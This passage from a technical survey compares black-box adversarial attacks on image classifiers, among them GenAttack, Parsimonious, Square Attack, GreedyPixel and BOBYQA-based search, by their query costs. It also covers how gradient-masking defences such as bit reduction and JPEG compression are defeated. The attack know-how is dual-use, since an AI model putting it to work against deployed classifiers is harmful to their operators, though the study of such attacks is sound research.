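For ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues start with much heavier mutation, changing half the values by up to 0.4ε. Whenever the best fitness fails to improve for 100 generations, the attack cuts both the share of values mutated and the maximum change by a tenth, down to minimums of 10% and 0.15ε. Large early changes explore the box, then smaller ones refine a good candidate. The small population also reduces the number of queries. In a test on 20 images, larger populations succeeded in fewer generations but used more queries overall, because every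 candidate requires a query.

Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack needed 2,126 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST, 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 237 times fewer on ImageNet. They used random targets, with 1,000 images from each of the two smaller datasets and 100 from ImageNet. The medians cover successful attacks only:

| Dataset | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: median queries | ZOO: success | ZOO: median queries |
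|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

The ratios for the two small datasets overstate GenAttack's advantage over ZOO. GenAttack stops at its first success, whereas ZOO continues to shrink the change and then starts again with another value of the constant c. With the settings that Chen and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one run takes up to 256,000 queries and all nine runs take up to 2.3 million. ZOO's median in the table is about 90% of the nine-run maximum, so it probably measures how long the program ran, including a lot of work to shrink changes that already fooled the classifier. If ZOO had made a single run with a good value of c, the ratio would have been at most about 320.

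The ImageNet ratio is less distorted, because Chen and colleagues fix c there and do not repeat the run. In their attack on the bagel photograph, about three-quarters of the queries came before the first success. ZOO's median comes from only 18 images, which were probably among the easiest to attack, so a comparison on the same images might have favoured GenAttack even more.

Newer gradient estimators are a better baseline than ZOO. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, replaced ZOO's pixel-by-pixel slope estimates with an estimate along a single random direction per step until the first success, and only then used extra queries to reduce the distortion. This cut the average number of queries needed to find an adversarial example, or to reach the same distortion, by at least 93% on all three datasets. When Alzantot and colleagues counted queries up to the first success on ImageNet,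 the median was 11,081 for GenAttack, 13,099 for AutoZOOM and 14,737 for the NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues reported a median of 11,550 for NES, which would reduce GenAttack's lead over it to 4%. Most of GenAttack's large advantage over ZOO is therefore due to the number of queries ZOO needs, and any reasonably query-efficient method would have shown a similar advantage.

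### Why many attacks search only the corners

GenAttack's candidates can lie anywhere in the feasible box, but many later attacks search only the box's corners. They do so because, if the loss were linear, at least one corner would minimise it over the box. The same argument justifies the steps of the Frank–Wolfe attack. A black-box attacker doesn't know which corner is best, but searching only corners leaves just two options per pixel value and no step size to tune.

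Strong white-box attacks tend to finish near corners of the box. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran projected gradient descent (PGD) to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. PGD repeatedly steps along the signs of the gradient and clips the result to the box. Most pixel changes ended at +ε or −ε, and ImageNet gave similar results. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and found that 70.43% of the changes were at ±ε.

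Part of this pattern comes from the attacks themselves. PGD moves every pixel value by the same amount, however small the slope, so a value that barely affects the loss will still reach its limit if its slope keeps the same sign. The pattern is therefore good evidence that corners are usually adequate, but weak evidence that the best solutions lie there.

A real loss may not have its minimum at a corner of the box. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel value as (η − 0.02)², with η between −0.05 and 0.05. The loss is 0.0049 at the lower end and 0.0009 at the upper end, but its minimum of zero is at η = 0.02. With thousands of pixel values, the region where the classifier outputs t could pass through the middle of the box and miss every corner. An attack that tried all 2ⁿ corners would then fail even though an adversarial example existed.

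In practice this seems to do little harm when the allowed perturbations form a box. Moon and colleagues' corner search fooled the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 48.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for 20 steps of white-box PGD. These attacks were untargeted, and a longer PGD run might have done better.

The restriction does much more harm under a limit on Euclidean distance. SignHunter, which searches for the signs of the gradient, uses the corners of the largest box that fits inside the permitted ball. For an MNIST image and a distance of 2, each pixel value can change by only 0.07, although the ball itself would let four pixels change from black to white. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried SignHunter on an adversarially trained network, which still classified 95.9% of the images correctly. Their own attack, which can concentrate the change in a small area, reduced the figure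 to 16.7%.

### The Parsimonious attack: choosing which pixels to raise

At a corner, every pixel value goes up or down by ε, with clipping at black and white, so the attacker only has to choose the set S of values that go up. The Parsimonious attack, by Moon and colleagues, searches for the set that maximises F(S), which in a targeted attack is the logarithm of the target's probability.

The attack uses the marginal gain of a pixel value, which is how much F rises when that value joins S, meaning it switches from −ε to +ε. A plain greedy search would measure the gain of every value outside S, add the one with the largest gain, and then measure all the others again, which would take far too many queries.

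Lazy greedy insertion avoids most of the repeated measurements by treating old gains as upper limits on the new ones. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, have gains of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The attack adds A and measures B again. If B's gain is now 0.5, it still exceeds C's old gain of 0.2, so the attack adds B without measuring C again. Insertion stops when the highest remaining gain is zero or less. Lazy greedy deletion then moves members of S back to −ε wherever this raises F. Finally, the attack compares S with its complement, which reverses every sign, and keeps the better of the two.

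To save more queries, the attack starts with blocks of pixels and later splits each block into four. The new blocks keep the sign of the old one until the search changes it. On ImageNet the first grid has 192 blocks, counting each colour channel separately, and the attack processes them in batches of 64 so it can start improving the image before measuring them all. Since S is empty at the start, the first query is the image with every pixel value lowered by ε. Most attacks succeed before the blocks become very small.

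### When gains grow instead of shrinking

The lazy shortcut is safe if F is submodular, which means that the gain from adding an element never increases as the set grows. Submodular functions have diminishing returns, and greedy methods come with guarantees for them. Moon and colleagues show with a two-pixel example that F need not be submodular. Both pixels start at zero, ε is 1, and

F = log(1 + exp(x₁ + x₂))

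| Pixels at +1 | x₁ + x₂ | F |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.127 |
| One | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both | 2 | 2.127 |

Moving the first pixel up gains 0.57, and moving the second gains 1.43. The curve is almost flat at the left and steeper at the right, so the first change increases the gain from the second. A lazy search would have recorded 0.57 as the upper limit on the second pixel's gain and could have chosen another pixel with a gain of 1 instead.

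This F is an untargeted loss, but the problem also affects targeted attacks. Take F = log pₜ with two classes, where the target's logit exceeds the other by x₁ − x₂. Raising the first pixel increases F by 0.57 if the second is at −1, and by 1.43 if the second is at +1. These are the same gains as before, and the larger one occurs when the second pixel lowers the target's probability.

For a submodular F that is never negative, repeated insertion and deletion is certain to find a value at least one-third as large as the best possible. Moon and colleagues prove a weaker version for other functions. If F* is the best possible value, then either S or its complement achieves at least

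(F* + ξλ) / 3

provided that F* + ξλ is not negative. Here λ measures the worst violation of diminishing returns between two elements. It is zero for a submodular function and negative otherwise, and in the two-pixel example it is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2.00 = −0.87. The number ξ counts pairs of elements and grows roughly with the square of the number that the search gets wrong. If S contains 100 elements that the best set does not, ξ is at least 4,950, so even small violations can make the bound useless. The attacker must also add a constant to log pₜ to keep F from being negative, and one-third of a number that consists mostly of this constant is not worth much.

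Without submodularity, the search is still guaranteed to end at a local optimum, where no single switch can raise F, if it alternates between insertion and deletion until neither helps. But Moon and colleagues run only one round of each per block size to save queries, so the attack they tested lacks even this guarantee.

The case for the method is therefore experimental. On CIFAR-10, greedy insertion reached about the same loss as white-box PGD, and local search did slightly better. Targeted attacks on an ImageNet network were tested on 1,000 images with random targets, an ε of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries. The Parsimonious attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, with an average of 7,485 queries and a median of 5,373. NES succeeded 99.7% of the time but needed 16,284 queries on average. On the images where NES succeeded, the Parsimonious attack used 55% fewer queries.

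### Square Attack: random patches

Square Attack also stays at the corners, but doesn't measure or store any gains. It takes one random guess at a time:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and apply it to the whole square.
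3. Query the classifier, and keep the new square only if the loss falls.
4. Repeat from step 2, with smaller squares as the attack goes on, until it succeeds or runs out of queries.

The squares can overlap and start at any pixel, whereas the Parsimonious attack's blocks have fixed positions. The attacker sets the share of the image that each square covers at first, and the attack halves this share eight times on a fixed schedule. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the first halving comes after 10 queries and the last after 8,000. For targeted attacks on images of 299 by 299 pixels, Andriushchenko and colleagues start at 1% of the image, or squares about 30 pixels wide. They allow 100,000 queries and stretch the schedule in proportion, so the squares are still 11 pixels wide after 2,000 queries. Large squares change the loss a lot while the image is far from the target class, and small ones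 help later, when a large square would probably undo earlier progress.

An ablation study, which changes one part of a method at a time, shows how much these choices matter. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images against an ordinary ImageNet network called ResNet-50, with ε at 0.05. Every version fooled the network on all the images, but the number of queries varied widely:

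| Shape of each change | Signs within each change | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
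| Square | One per colour channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The shape makes the largest difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the first layer of most image networks, which slides a small filter across the picture. The filter responds most strongly when its whole window lies inside the changed area. A 3 by 3 filter fits in 16 positions inside a 6 by 6 square of changed pixels. With the same 36 pixels, a 4 by 9 rectangle allows 14 positions and a 3 by 12 rectangle allows 10, while scattered pixels may allow none.

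A single sign per channel helps for the same reason as block perturbations, which is that neighbouring pixels often have similar slopes. It is less clear why the stripes help, as Andriushchenko and colleagues found only that networks are very sensitive to them. On VGG-16, another ImageNet network, the median was one query, so the starting stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

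The convergence proof applies to a related method rather than to the attack itself. It assumes a smooth loss, no limits on the pixels, and independent signs within each square. The proof fails with a single sign per channel, because the search can then miss some patterns of slopes. If the slopes alternated between positive and negative like the squares of a chessboard, a 2 by 2 patch of one sign would have no effect on a linear loss. The version with independent signs takes about twice as many queries as the final one.

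Targeted attacks are much harder for Square Attack too. On Inception-v3, it succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images with random targets, using an average of 4,584 queries and a median of 2,859, compared with 197 and 24 for untargeted attacks. The next-best targeted method in the comparison averaged 6,662 queries. Under a limit on Euclidean distance, however, Square Attack's targeted version failed on 33.5% of images, more than either method it was tested against. Its advantage in targeted attacks seems to depend on a box constraint, which limits the change to each pixel value separately.

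### One candidate or several

Square Attack keeps a single candidate, while GenAttack keeps six. Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) compared methods of both kinds in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*. The (1+1) evolution strategy adds random noise to one candidate and keeps the result if it is better. CMA-ES draws 25 candidates per generation from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches this distribution towards the best of them. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the (1+1) strategy succeeded in 6.22% of targeted attacks on ResNet-50, and CMA-ES succeeded in 77.09%.

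Qiu and colleagues suggest that the larger population may explain the difference, but say this needs further study. CMA-ES also learns which directions have worked, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. Square Attack accepts and rejects changes in the same way as the (1+1) strategy, but proposes full-strength patches instead of general noise. More than half of its successful targeted attacks on Inception-v3 took fewer than 3,000 queries. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that good proposals can make up for the lack of a population.

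NES succeeded only 4.24% of the time in the same experiment. This is a poor measure of the method because Qiu and colleagues set its population to one, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each gradient estimate.

### GreedyPixel: one pixel at a time

GreedyPixel, from 2025, returns to changing individual pixels. A colour pixel has three values, and each can go up or down by ε, which gives eight combinations. The attack tries all eight on one pixel, keeps the best if it lowers the loss, and moves on to the next pixel. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, and one over a 224-by-224 ImageNet image takes 401,408.

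GreedyPixel needs more access than the other attacks here because it uses a substitute network's gradient as well as the target network's scores. It ranks the pixels by the size of that gradient and starts with those that seem most influential. The substitute affects only the order of the pixels, and GreedyPixel uses the target's scores to decide whether to keep each change.

Wang and colleagues also tested a random order, which requires no substitute. They ran untargeted attacks with a budget of four grey levels and up to 20,000 queries:

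| Order of pixels | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: average queries | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 2,220 | 54.9% | 14,149 |
| From a substitute | 100% | 1,997 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| From the target network itself | 100% | 1,510 | 86.1% | 7,826 |

The substitute raises the success rate by only five percentage points even on ImageNet, so an attacker without one can still use the method. The last row, which requires white-box access, shows how much a perfect ranking would help.

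Wang and colleagues call GreedyPixel the strongest black-box attack to date, but it does not need the fewest queries. Their main comparisons omit Square Attack. With the same limit of four grey levels on pixel changes, Square Attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 99.7% of ImageNet images and averaged 652 queries, although the images and the copy of the network may have differed from those used to test GreedyPixel. GreedyPixel's advantage is that it leaves most pixels unchanged. Participants in a 30-person study judged 49 of 50 of its ImageNet examples indistinguishable from the originals.

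The claim that GreedyPixel approaches the global optimum is also too strong. Wang and colleagues write that after one full pass, no change to a single pixel can lower the loss. That would be true if pixels did not affect one another, but the best choice for the first pixel may change once the attack has altered the others. The attack reaches a local optimum only when it completes a pass without accepting any change, and even then another corner may have a lower loss.

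GreedyPixel comes close to matching white-box attacks on adversarially trained networks. With 20,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 16.4%, 14.0% and 21.3% of CIFAR-10 images against three such networks, compared with 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8% for AutoAttack, which had full access to the networks. These attacks were also untargeted, so the results don't show how well GreedyPixel can reach a chosen class.

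### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences make a network look robust through gradient masking, which spoils the gradients that white-box attacks follow but leaves adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

Rounding an image before classifying it makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding. One defence that Alzantot and colleagues attacked removes three bits from every pixel value, which leaves steps of eight grey levels. Against this defence, ZOO, which relies on tiny changes, succeeded in only 8% of targeted attacks on ImageNet. GenAttack makes changes of several grey levels and compares only the results. It succeeded in 95% of attacks, with a median of 16,301 queries.

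The GenAttack paper also tests JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in the image. ZOO never succeeded against it on ImageNet, whereas GenAttack succeeded 89% of the time with a median of 23,822 queries. However, this test used a larger ε of 0.15, or 38 grey levels, so the result doesn't show that compression is ineffective at the usual ε.

A third defence deletes half the pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest, so the same image gets different scores each time. GenAttack averaged the scores from 32 queries for each candidate and reached the target in 70% of CIFAR-10 attacks, again with ε at 0.15. The median was 5,888 candidates, or about 188,000 queries. Random search is possible against a noisy classifier, but averaging requires many more queries.

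Square Attack gives similar evidence for untargeted attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on networks trained with two defences that constrain the logits, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. The table shows the share of images that each network still classified correctly under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Network | PGD, one run | PGD, many runs | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
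|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

The first network resisted a single run of PGD on 62.4% of images. With 10,000 random starting points, PGD reduced this to 4.1%, and Square Attack came close to that figure in a single run of up to 20,000 queries. Bandits did worse than Square Attack on all four networks, as one would expect from a method that estimates gradients. But SignHunter doesn't estimate gradients either, and it did hardly better than a single run of PGD on MNIST, so avoiding gradient estimates is not enough to defeat gradient masking.

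The difference was even larger for one defence that averages the network's output over many points around the image. It appeared to protect 76.1% of ImageNet images when tested with PGD at a budget of eight grey levels, but Square Attack reduced this to 0.4%.

Direct search can also compete where gradients are informative, if the number of queries hardly matters. On a well-known adversarially trained MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% that the best white-box attacks had reached. On a second network it reduced accuracy to 92.58%, beating the previous record of 93.33%. It ran up to 50 times on each image with 20,000 queries per run, for a maximum of a million queries per image. That is practical for a network's owner but not for an attacker who pays for each query.

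## Fitting a local model of the loss

Square Attack uses each loss value to decide whether to keep a change, then discards the value. A model-based method keeps recent loss values and fits a simple function, called the model, to them. The attacker can minimise the model without any queries, then use one query to check the loss at the model's minimum.

The model is reliable only near the points used to fit it, so the attacker minimises it within a trust region, the area within a given radius of the best point so far. Trust-region schemes are still the most widely used model-based methods, according to *Enhancing Model Based Derivative Free Optimization using Direct Search* (2026).

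### One step with two variables

Suppose an attacker controls two variables, v₁ and v₂, which can each change by up to 0.05 in either direction. The loss starts at 3.00. Raising v₁ alone by 0.02 gives a loss of 2.90, and raising v₂ alone by 0.02 gives 3.04. The slopes are therefore −0.10/0.02 = −5 and 0.04/0.02 = 2, and the linear function that matches all three values is

m(v) = 3.00 − 5v₁ + 2v₂

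If the trust region lets each variable move by up to 0.02, the model is lowest at the corner where v₁ is 0.02 and v₂ is −0.02. It predicts a loss of 3.00 − 0.10 − 0.04 = 2.86 there. Suppose the attacker queries this point and measures a loss of 2.89. The loss has fallen by 0.11, which is 79% of the predicted 0.14. That is close enough for the attacker to move there and try a larger region.

The attacker now has four points, but a linear function of two variables can generally match only three. The attacker therefore drops the point with v₂ = 0.02, which is farthest from the new best point. The remaining three give slopes of −5 in v₁ and 0.5 in v₂, so lowering v₂ still seems to help, but much less than the first model suggested. If the region grows to 0.04 in each direction, the new model is lowest at v₁ = 0.05, v₂ = −0.05, a corner of the feasible box.

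### BOBYQA and the least-change rule

Powell (2009), in *The BOBYQA algorithm for bound constrained optimization without derivatives*, describes a solver that works this way with quadratic functions. The name stands for Bound Optimization BY Quadratic Approximation, and the bounds are separate limits on each variable, as in the feasible box. For b variables, the model is

m(x + p) = a + c·p + ½ pᵀMp

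Here x is the best point so far and p is a step away from it. The number a is the loss at x, c holds the b slopes, and M is a symmetric b by b matrix of curvatures. Each diagonal entry of M measures how a variable's slope changes as that variable moves. The other entries are interactions, which measure how moving one variable changes the slope of another.

The model must equal the loss at each of the q sample points. Each of these interpolation conditions can determine at most one unknown. A full quadratic in b variables has 1 + b + b(b + 1)/2 unknowns, so with 50 variables it has 1,326, while a linear model has 51. On CIFAR-10, fitting one full quadratic in 50 pixel values would use 44% of a 3,000-query budget.

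Powell typically uses 2b + 1 points, or 101 for 50 variables, which leaves most of the curvatures undetermined. BOBYQA therefore chooses, from all the quadratics that match the samples, the one whose M differs least from the previous M. It measures the difference by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the entries.

The two-variable example shows how this works. Suppose the attacker keeps all four points and fits a quadratic, with M starting at zero. There are six unknowns and only four conditions. The linear model was 0.03 too low at the fourth point, and the new model has to correct this. A curvature of 75 in v₂ would be enough, and so would an interaction of −75 between the two variables. The squared entries of M would then sum to 5,625 or 11,250, since the interaction appears in M twice. The smallest possible sum is 3,750, which comes from a curvature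 of 50 and an interaction of −25. The rule therefore gives

m(v) = 3.00 − 5v₁ + 1.5v₂ − 25v₁v₂ + 25v₂²

This function matches all four losses. It splits the error between v₂ and the combination of the two variables, because the samples are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Powell first tried the rule to save computing time, but it also greatly reduced the number of function values needed. In one test, BOBYQA minimised a sum of squares built from sines and cosines of 80 variables. The ranges cover five random problems:

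| Sample points per model | Function values needed |
|---|---|
| 86 (b + 6) | 8,993 to 10,079 |
| 161 (2b + 1) | 3,318 to 3,609 |
| 3,321 (full quadratic) | 7,384 to 7,578 |

The full quadratic uses nearly half of its function values before its first step. The smaller model can start much sooner and can succeed without accurate curvatures. When Powell minimised quadratic functions, the final error in the curvature matrix M was more than half the size of the true matrix, yet the solver had reduced its distance from the minimum at least a millionfold.

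These results are experimental and have little theoretical support. *Hermite-type modifications of BOBYQA for optimization with some partial derivatives* (2022) notes that BOBYQA is efficient in practice, but that there is no proof it reaches a stationary point from every starting point. A reformulated version has such a proof but is less efficient.

### Moving, resizing and replacing

Once BOBYQA has its first model, a normal iteration has four steps:

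1. Minimise the model within the trust region and the bounds.
2. Evaluate the loss at that point, and move there if the loss is lower than at the current best point.
3. Divide the actual fall in the loss by the predicted fall, and use this ratio to set the next radius.
4. Replace one old sample with the new one and update the model.

After a step that reaches the edge of the trust region, the radius normally doubles if the ratio is above 0.7, halves if the ratio is 0.1 or less, and otherwise stays the same. The ratio of 0.79 in the example would double the radius.

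BOBYQA tends to drop the samples farthest from the best one, but it also has to keep the remaining samples well spread. If the three samples in the two-variable example lay on one straight line, they would give no information about the slope across that line. BOBYQA therefore sometimes evaluates a new point only to improve the spread, even if that point is unlikely to lower the loss.

### The attack on an image classifier

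Ughi and colleagues chose BOBYQA because it had worked well in climate modelling, where each evaluation takes a lot of computation. They couldn't apply it to a whole image at once. In *Improving the Flexibility and Robustness of Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Solvers*, Cartis, Fiala and colleagues (2018) point out that these solvers typically need one more evaluation than there are variables before they can take a step. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 3,073 queries, which exceeds the budget of 3,000.

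The attack therefore runs the solver repeatedly on small batches of variables. For a large image, it goes as follows:

1. Start from the unchanged image and divide it into a coarse grid of blocks.
2. Rank the blocks by local contrast, and take the next b.
3. Query the current image and b altered copies, each with a different block moved, and fit a linear model to the b + 1 losses.
4. Minimise the model within the trust region, query the result, replace one sample and refit. Do this a few times.
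5. Add the resulting change to the perturbation and return to step 2 for the next batch.
6. After covering the whole grid, halve the height and width of the blocks and start again.

The attack ends when the classifier outputs t or the query budget runs out. In the version Ughi and colleagues used for their later comparison, the first grid has only 12 variables, so 13 queries are enough to fit a model that covers the entire picture.

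The published pseudocode tests for success only after a full pass over a grid. This could waste hundreds of queries on a fine grid, and a later batch could undo a success. The attacker can avoid both problems by checking the label after every query, since each query already returns the scores.

### Batch size, model and radius

In their first paper, Ughi and colleagues compared batches of 25, 50 and 100 variables by averaging the loss over 20 images. After fitting each model, they allowed five more queries for the two smaller sizes and ten for the largest. Batch size made little difference, though batches of 25 needed slightly fewer queries on ImageNet. They chose 50 as a compromise, but the published version of their later comparison uses 25.

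Batch size matters so little because the three sizes need similar numbers of queries per variable. Batches of 25, 50 and 100 variables take 31, 56 and 111 queries, or 1.24, 1.12 and 1.11 per variable, so going beyond 50 saves almost no queries. Smaller batches let the attacker act on the slopes sooner, because it measures every slope in a batch before using any of them.

The second choice was between a linear model with b + 1 samples and a quadratic one with 2b + 1. The larger set lets the quadratic model fit the curvature along each variable, but the model initially omits interactions between variables. Ughi and colleagues chose the linear model because, per batch, the quadratic one lowered the loss no further and took 50 more queries to set up.

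They illustrate this comparison with only one MNIST image, which is weak evidence for such an important choice. But that test used a large budget, ε = 0.3, and curvature should matter most when pixel values can change a lot. The part of the loss due to slopes grows in proportion to the size of the change, and the part due to curvature grows with its square, so curvature matters only a tenth as much relative to the slopes at ε = 0.005 as at 0.05. If the quadratic model doesn't help at 0.3, it is unlikely to help at the smaller budgets used for colour images.

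They set the third parameter, the starting radius, to one third of the space in which the perturbation can move. With this radius, the solver usually reached a corner of the box within five steps and then hardly moved, so they saw little use in allowing more queries per batch. The attack can in principle stop anywhere in the box, but it usually ends at a corner, and Square Attack and the Parsimonious attack search only corners.

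Five steps is about what we would expect from Powell's rule for the radius. The two-variable example used a square trust region for simplicity, but BOBYQA limits the Euclidean length of each step. With ε at 0.05, each variable has an interval of 0.10, and the starting radius is a third of that, or 0.033. With 50 variables, a corner is 0.05 × √50 = 0.35 from the centre. If the radius doubles every time, three steps cover at most 0.033 + 0.067 + 0.133 = 0.23, and a fourth brings the total to 0.50. Reaching a corner therefore takes at least four steps, and doing so within five suggests that the linear model usually predicts well enough for the radius to keep growing.

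This starting radius can be too large for some pixels. Powell's program requires each interval to be at least twice the starting radius, or 0.067 here, but a pure black pixel has an interval of only 0.05. The attack uses Py-BOBYQA, a Python version of the solver by Cartis and colleagues. Py-BOBYQA has an option to rescale every interval to run from 0 to 1, according to the Numerical Algorithms Group's user guide, *Using Py-BOBYQA*.

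### How much of the attack is finite differences

The Numerical Algorithms Group's guide page *When to use Py-BOBYQA* describes the solver as one that does not estimate derivatives by finite differencing. In this attack, however, the first model's slopes are one-sided finite differences, because the model is built from the loss at the current point and at one step along each variable.

The main difference from ZOO at this stage is the step size. A step of 0.033 is more than eight grey levels, so unlike ZOO's steps of 0.0001, it would not be lost when the image is saved as an ordinary file. Small rounding errors in the scores would also affect the slope much less. But a larger step increases the error from curvature, which is half the curvature times the step size. In the quadratic fitted to the two-variable example, v₂ has a curvature of 50, so a step of 0.02 adds an error of 0.5, which is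 why the linear model had a slope of 2 for v₂ and the quadratic has 1.5.

A large step also makes some of the model's predictions more reliable than others. If raising a block lowers the loss, the attacker has already tested a move in the right direction. But if raising it increases the loss, the model predicts that lowering it will reduce the loss by the same amount, which the attacker hasn't tested. In the example, raising v₂ added 0.04 to the loss, but lowering it after v₁ had moved removed only 0.01.

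The attack goes beyond finite differences in its later steps. The first model comes from changing one variable at a time, so it cannot capture interactions between variables. The next query changes all the variables together, which tests whether their separate effects add up. If the loss falls much less than predicted, the trust region shrinks. The versions of NES and Frank–Wolfe described earlier have no such check and take each step whether or not it lowers the loss.

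Each later query also updates the slopes, whereas measuring them all again would take about b queries. But replacing one sample changes the list of slopes along only one direction, so after five replacements in a batch of 50, at least 45 of the 50 independent directions still depend on the original measurements. The first fit uses 51 of every 56 queries, so about nine-tenths of the attack's queries are finite differences.

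The least-change rule has no effect in this version. A linear function can always match b + 1 well-spread samples exactly, so no change to M is needed and it stays at zero. Powell's own program requires at least b + 2 samples. Py-BOBYQA accepts b + 1, although its default is 2b + 1.

The attack is therefore closer to COBYLA, an earlier solver by Powell that uses linear models. Ughi and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but they named the attack after BOBYQA because COBYLA treats the constraints differently and because their method could also use quadratic models.

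### Bayesian optimisation as an alternative

Bayesian optimisation also fits a model to past queries, but it usually searches the whole box instead of a small region. Its model is typically a Gaussian process, which predicts the loss at every untested point and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method then queries a point where the predicted loss is low, or where the prediction is uncertain enough that the real loss might be low.

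Gaussian process models work best when there are few variables and each evaluation takes a great deal of time or computation. Cartis and colleagues warn that these models can be slow to build from many observations. In the standard method, the computation grows with the cube of the number of samples, so a refit after 3,000 queries takes 216,000 times as much work as one after 50. BOBYQA avoids this growth by keeping the number of samples fixed.

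The number of variables is probably a bigger problem for an attacker. In a box with thousands of dimensions, almost every point is far from all the samples, and the Gaussian process gives little information about the loss there. Bayesian optimisation would therefore need coarse grids too. It could be a reasonable choice for the first grid of 12 variables, but would become less suitable as the blocks got smaller.

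### Solvers for thousands of variables

Splitting the image into batches works around the solver's limits. According to *Randomized Subspace Derivative-Free Optimization with Quadratic Models and Second-Order Convergence* (2024), difficulties start at about 1,000 variables, when building the model takes significant computation and the model's error can grow rapidly.

Several newer solvers handle this with random subspaces. The method in *Scalable Subspace Methods for Derivative-Free Nonlinear Least-Squares Optimization* (2021) draws a few random directions, fits a small model along them and takes a trust-region step. It is designed for sums of squares, and the log-odds loss is not one. *Q-fully Quadratic Modeling and its Application in a Random Subspace Derivative-free Method* (2023) uses quadratic models and covers more general functions, but only in unconstrained problems. *A New Two-dimensional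 Model-based Subspace Method for Large-scale Unconstrained Derivative-free Optimization* (2023) searches two dimensions at a time and leaves large constrained problems to future work.

Random directions could suit an l-infinity budget because each one changes every pixel, whereas a batch of 50 blocks leaves the rest of a fine grid untouched. But when 50 directions all affect the same 3,072 pixel values, the limits on each pixel constrain all 50 variables together. Ughi and colleagues say they could not try more sophisticated liftings for a similar reason, because Py-BOBYQA accepts only separate limits on each variable.

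The solver CLARSTA may remove that obstacle. *Random-subspace Ellipsoidal Trust-region Methods for Derivative-free Optimization* (2026) cites it as a random-subspace method for convex constraints. The feasible box is convex because it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Building a new linear model in 50 random directions would still take about 50 queries, the same as for 50 blocks. Such an attack would therefore save queries only if steps in the random directions lowered the loss more than steps in the blocks do.

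## How the methods compare in experiments

Most of the query counts so far come from papers that introduced a new attack, each with its own networks, images and query budget. Ughi and colleagues instead ran five solvers on the same targeted attacks: GenAttack, Parsimonious, Square Attack, Frank–Wolfe and their own BOBYQA method. One of the two corner searches, Square or Parsimonious, usually came first. Ten months earlier, the same researchers had tested BOBYQA on different networks and judged it more favourably.

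### Reading a success curve

The comparison shows each solver's results as a curve, with the number of queries along the bottom and the share of attacks that have succeeded up the side. Let tₐ be the number of queries that attack a needed, or infinity if it failed. The height of the curve after r queries is then

(number of attacks with tₐ ≤ r) / (number of all attacks)

The height of a curve at its right-hand end is the success rate for the full budget. The point where the curve reaches 0.5 gives the number of queries needed to succeed in half of the attacks. If a curve goes flat, extra queries have stopped helping, either because the solver is stuck or because the remaining boxes contain no adversarial example. If two curves cross, the better solver depends on the budget.

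Many papers give only a success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack. This average can make a better attack look worse. Suppose two attacks try the same 100 images with a budget of 10,000 queries. Attack A succeeds on the 50 easiest images, with 100 queries each, and fails on the rest. Attack B does equally well on those 50 and also succeeds on 40 harder images, with 2,000 queries each:

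| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 50 | 90 |
| Average queries per success | 100 | 944 |
| Median queries per success | 100 | 100 |
| Average, counting each failure as 10,000 | 5,050 | 1,850 |

B's success curve is never below A's, but B averages nine times as many queries per success because it succeeds on harder images. The median query counts are equal, so they don't reflect B's 40 extra successes. Counting each failure as the full query budget correctly ranks B ahead of A, although the result then depends on the budget.

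*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) follows the usual practice of calculating average and median query counts from successful attacks only. This makes little difference in its CIFAR-10 test, where every attack fooled the network on at least 99.8% of images. But on an ImageNet network, SimBA succeeded on only 84.8% of images, with an average of 1,567 queries. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries, the limit, would raise that average to about 2,850.

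### Five solvers on the same networks

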